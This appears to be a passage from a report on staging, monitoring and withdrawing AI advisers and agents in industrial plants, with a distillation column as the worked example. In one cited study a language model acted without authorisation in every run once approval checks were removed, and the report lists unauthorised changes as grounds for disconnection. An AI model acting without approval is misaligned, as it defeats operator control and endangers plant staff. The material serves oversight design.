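| 1. Offline tests | A written authority statement and a fixed version | Answer test cases, with no connection to the plant | Test leader | It fails, and returns to the supplier |
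| 2. Shadow mode | 299 independent simulated overfills without dangerous advice | Read live data while nobody uses its output | Control engineer | It misses a data fault, or can write to the controls |
| 3. Non-urgent advice | Three months of shadow mode, with every data fault caught and every disagreement explained | Answer engineers' questions about maintenance and past events | Engineering manager | 4 dangerous answers in 100 |
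| 4. Advice during upsets | At least 29 crew runs without a failure, and separate results for unfamiliar faults | Advise the crew after a level alarm, on tested faults only | Operations manager | One dangerous answer during a real alarm, or a failed monthly test |
| 5. Actions approved one by one | Offline and shadow tests of the agent, tested barriers, and trials in which operators reject dangerous proposals | Make one change within fixed limits after an operator approves it | Operations manager | A change without approval, or approval of a dangerous change |
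| 6. Bounded action without approval | A safety case for the barriers, three months at step 5 with no proposal that would trigger the fallback, and a better trip | Change the target level and feed within fixed limits | Plant manager | A third call on the fallback in a year |

The AI in the last two steps is an agent, so it has to start again from offline tests even if the adviser has worked well for years. The adviser's record shows how well it answers questions but gives little evidence of what happens when a system acts on its own answers every five minutes.

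Each accountable person must have the power to stop the AI. The operator at the panel needs that power too, and must be able to use it without asking anyone. The operators at Yokkaichi telephoned a manager first. But if a manager gives an operator ten seconds to check a proposal, the manager should be accountable for the approval, not the operator.

Software has to enforce the approvals. In the Greek grid assistant, each approval produces a token that works once, for one user, one tool and one set of inputs. Mylonas and colleagues ran the assistant 1,416 times with four language models, and no action that needed approval went ahead without it. When they removed the checking software, one of the same models acted without authorisation in all 45 runs that called for approval.

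### What shadow mode can find

Shadow mode is good at finding everyday problems that a simulator leaves out. A flow meter may report in units the AI doesn't expect, or a reading may arrive two minutes late. The search may keep returning a procedure the plant has replaced. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes makes about 4,000 proposals in two weeks, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 proposals will probably show up.

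However, the column overfills only once in ten years, so it has about a 1 in 260 chance of overfilling during two weeks of shadow mode and a 5 per cent chance during six months. Testers therefore have to use simulator trials for the serious cases. As a middle course between shadow mode and simulation, they can also freeze the level reading that the shadow system receives while the real instrument and the plant carry on as normal.

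An adviser is hard to test in shadow mode because nobody asks it anything. Software can send it a standard question at every alarm, and staff can add questions from the shift log. Someone then has to judge each answer that differs from what the crew did. The rate of agreement between the AI and the crew isn't a measure of accuracy, because the crew may have been wrong and a learned controller's method may be better than theirs.

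Shadow mode also can't show where the AI's own actions would lead. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tested a controller on records of real production batches. At each step the controller received the recorded state of the process and proposed a setting, but its proposal had no effect on the next state, which also came from the record. Suppose the column's agent proposes raising the feed by 2 percentage points at five checks in a row. In shadow mode the real feed never moves, so the log contains five small proposals, each made under normal conditions. With real authority, the agent would have raised the feed from 100 to 110 per cent.

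Live trials have a different weakness because their starting conditions can vary. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on real equipment, and notes that the experiments began from different states. The starting states could therefore explain part of any difference in the results.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

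Grid operators have mostly begun with work that isn't urgent. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, suggests ways to reroute power around overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes it as working on problems expected later the same day or the next day. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The tool gives the evidence for and against several options, because operators who see a single recommendation can only accept or reject it.

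The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, began its use of AI with planned maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a pilot in which operators kept the final decision and any further use of AI would need testing, review and executive approval. The system is now in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an executive at its supplier, OATI. Each night, before the reviewers start work, it takes under eight minutes to check more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day.

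Khuhro gives no figure for how many problems the system misses. He reports that a conference panel, when asked about missed problems, recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But reviewers who start from the nightly report may look less closely at requests it didn't flag. A grid operator could measure this by having someone check a random sample of those requests without seeing the report. One part of the Californian system also monitors critical outages continuously and sends alerts as conditions change, which is closer to advice during upsets and needs separate evidence.

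At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, TotalEnergies and Honeywell are piloting an assistant that warns operators of trouble before the alarms sound. It has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes ahead, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Twelve minutes' warning would be useful on the column, which takes about ten minutes to overfill. The article doesn't report how many forecasts were false or how many events the assistant missed, and a plant would need both figures before letting crews rely on the assistant.

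Some plants have given AI direct control. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, connected them to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions, and extended their control in three phases. It reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but says detailed evaluation is continuing. The announcement doesn't include the conditions for moving from one phase to the next. Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, finished a proof of concept for autonomous operation in live production. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) describes the benefits as potential.

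*BALLAST* (2026) proposes a commissioning plan with explicit conditions for a security tool that keeps changing a control system's settings to confuse attackers. The tool would spend 14 days in shadow mode and could leave it only after its prediction error had stayed below a limit for seven days in a row. It would then run for 14 days with double the usual safety margin and at half the usual maximum frequency. A single violation would return the plant to fixed settings, and the tool would need 5,000 cycles without one to pass.

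At the fastest rate allowed, one cycle every four minutes, 14 days contain 5,040 cycles, so the tool could complete the required 5,000 on time only by running at almost full speed throughout. If the cycles were independent, 5,000 without a violation would be evidence that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,700. They would provide little evidence about how the tool performs in conditions that don't occur in those two weeks.

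The most relevant evidence on AI advice during upsets comes from simulators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared operators with AI decision support to a group with only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. The group with AI support performed better overall in two of the scenarios, and in one of these it was also more accurate and had fewer alarms. This is a good reason to test such advice, including some that is wrong, with the plant's own crews.

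### Why a plant may stop at any step

A plant may be right to limit its AI to non-urgent advice permanently. An AI that finds old incident reports in seconds saves engineers time even if it never advises control-room operators. The later steps take more work to justify, and the benefit may not increase enough to make up for it. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) points out that mistakenly deploying a controller can cause safety violations, while mistakenly holding one back loses only the difference in performance between the AI and the fallback.

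On the column, the last step shows how quickly the cost of evidence rises. Three months without a proposal that would trigger the fallback shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such proposals come less than about 12 times a year. If the fallback fails 1 time in 100, the agent could still add 0.12 overfills a year to the present 0.1, which would more than double the accident frequency. To stay within the owner's target, the trip would have to fail no more often than:

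0.0001 ÷ (0.22 × 0.1) = 0.0045, or about 1 time in 220

That means a SIL 2 trip. The alternative is three years of approved actions without such a proposal, which would require operators to approve about 105,000 changes a year. Google gave up a similar arrangement because it was too much work. If the agent would save only a little steam, the plant has no good reason to do either.

Stopping can also lead to accidents. If an adviser really would halve the operators' failure rate, keeping it out of the control room leaves the column with twice as many accidents as it could have. But unlike an accident, that decision can be reversed when the plant has better evidence.

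### A withdrawal rule

CISA advises plants to set thresholds for going back to systems without AI, but leaves the numbers to them. Suppose the column's owner tolerates dangerous advice in up to 1 per cent of answers. An adviser that exactly meets this limit has a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 100, so withdrawing it after the first would usually be a mistake. If the plant waits for four, the chance of a false withdrawal is 1 minus the chances of seeing none, one, two or three:

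1 − (0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 + 0.061) = 0.018, or about 2 per cent

If the true rate is 5 per cent, the same rule catches the adviser about 74 per cent of the time:

1 − (0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081 + 0.140) = 0.742

The plant should withdraw the adviser at the fourth dangerous answer, even if it hasn't finished the 100 cases. If the true rate is 5 per cent, that answer comes after 80 cases on average. The plant can also set stricter limits for the early cases, to catch an adviser that has become much worse.

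| Withdraw after | False withdrawal at a true rate of 1% | Detection at 5% | Detection at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dangerous answers in the first 20 | 1.7% | 26% | 93% |
| 3 in the first 50 | 1.4% | 46% | 99.9% |
| 4 in 100 | 1.8% | 74% | almost 100% |

Using all three limits together raises the chance of a false withdrawal to no more than 5 per cent.

The time needed to collect 100 cases depends on where they come from. Engineers might ask 100 non-urgent questions in two weeks, but 100 real overfills would take 1,000 years. To test advice during upsets, the plant could run 100 fresh simulated faults every month, which an expert could score in about a day. The column has less than a 1 per cent chance of overfilling in any month, so a month's delay in discovering a worse adviser is usually tolerable. Repeating the test also improves detection, because an adviser with a true error rate of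 5 per cent has only about a 7 per cent chance of staying below the four-in-100 limit twice. But an adviser with a true error rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 20 per cent chance of failing at least one of the year's 12 tests.

If reviewers miss 1 in 5 dangerous answers, the chance of detecting a true dangerous-answer rate of 5 per cent falls from 74 to 57 per cent. Operators' acceptance of the advice cannot replace a review. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, reports an acceptance rate of 70 to 85 per cent for a grid assistant, but that rate doesn't measure how much of the advice was good, because operators accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

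For an agent, the plant can count calls on the fallback. If the agent averages one call a year, as the safety case claims, the chance of three or more in a year is about 8 per cent. If it averages one a month, the third call would come after three months on average.

Some single errors should lead to immediate withdrawal, because the software around the AI was supposed to make them impossible:

- The AI writes to a setting outside its permissions, or acts without a required approval.
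- It hides an alarm that it had no permission to hide.
- The display shows old readings as current ones.
- The plant discovers that it has been running an untested version.

If the AI makes even one unauthorised change, the plant should disconnect it completely until engineers find the cause, instead of moving it back a single step. The change means that a barrier in the safety case doesn't work, and nobody knows what else it will let through. One dangerous answer in 100, by contrast, is within what the owner agreed to tolerate.

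It is harder to decide what to do after a dangerous answer during a real alarm, because even a good adviser will eventually give one. But real alarms of this kind are so rare on the column that the plant loses little if it stops using the adviser during upsets while it investigates. If the same question produces the same bad answer again, engineers can block that kind of question and retest the adviser on the others.

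### Drift and change control

An adviser can become less useful even if its software doesn't change, for instance if unfamiliar faults become more common. The plant therefore has to monitor the faults and questions that reach the adviser as well as the quality of its answers. A sudden rise in refusals, or in questions about equipment that the tests didn't cover, is an early warning. CISA suggests statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags any figure outside its normal range.

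Deliberate changes are easier to manage. An update invalidates much of the old test evidence, so a new version of the model should pass its offline tests and then start in shadow mode beside the old one. Yokkaichi introduced a new version of its controller after a maintenance shutdown in 2022, and its staff told Yokogawa that they can return to the current model if the next one doesn't work. Before going back, a plant has to check that the old version still matches its current equipment and settings. If engineers have since changed a trip setting, last year's adviser with last year's documents would still give the old setting in its answers.

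A change elsewhere in the control system can matter just as much. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI supervisor on simulated distillation columns. In the full system, a safety gate corrected the harmful proposals the supervisor made during normal operation. When the researchers removed the predictive controller between the supervisor and the basic control loops, all 50 runs finished without a failure, but the harm from those proposals reappeared because the remaining controls were weaker. A plant that replaces a controller beneath an approved agent should therefore treat the combination as new.

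The plant should also avoid letting the AI learn continuously from live operation. Khuhro reports that users of the California system give feedback for future versions, and that control rooms should not update a model blindly in real time because they need reproducible, validated behaviour.

### Records and near misses

After an incident, investigators need to know what the AI received, what it displayed and what the crew did next. For each answer, the plant should save:

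- the exact question and the time
- the readings as they reached the AI, with their own timestamps
- the passages it retrieved, with revision numbers
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the search software
- the answer as it appeared on the screen
- the operator's next actions, and any decision by the safety filter

The plant has to record the AI's advice when it is given, because a language model asked the same question later may word its answer differently or recommend something else. The clocks that time the advice and the operator's actions also have to match. On a column that fills in ten minutes, a two-minute error could make it look as if the operator acted before seeing the advice.

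*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned trial at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Laboratory tests would be followed by a control-room pilot in which the assistant can't operate anything. The system would log when each anomaly began and compare every operator command with the AI's recommendations. A plant should keep such a log where the AI can't alter it.

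The same records help find near misses, such as dangerous advice that an operator rejected or a proposal that the filter blocked. These happen far more often than accidents, but many will go unreported if operators expect blame, or if they like the adviser and fear losing it. The plant should therefore also have someone outside the shift review a random sample of answers. CISA wants suppliers to tell customers when they find that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A plant could require this in the contract and agree to report its own near misses in return, so that other sites learn of a mistake before they repeat it, which did not happen with the warning from Davis-Besse.

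### Switching the AI off

Withdrawing an AI adviser can be dangerous if the operators have lost the skill to run the plant without it. A manager who discovers a fault in the adviser then has to choose between bad advice and an unprepared crew, and may leave the faulty adviser in use.

Regular drills without the adviser, perhaps once a month during steady running and a few times a year on the simulator, help prevent this. CISA recommends teaching staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, and a drill is a good time to practise this. If the plant has an agent, the crew should also press its disconnect button and confirm that the old settings return and that everyone knows who is controlling the feed.

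If a crew is slower to cut the feed than it was before the AI adviser was installed, it needs more practice. Until it regains its earlier speed, the plant could add an experienced operator to that shift, so that the plant can still withdraw the adviser at once if the adviser fails.
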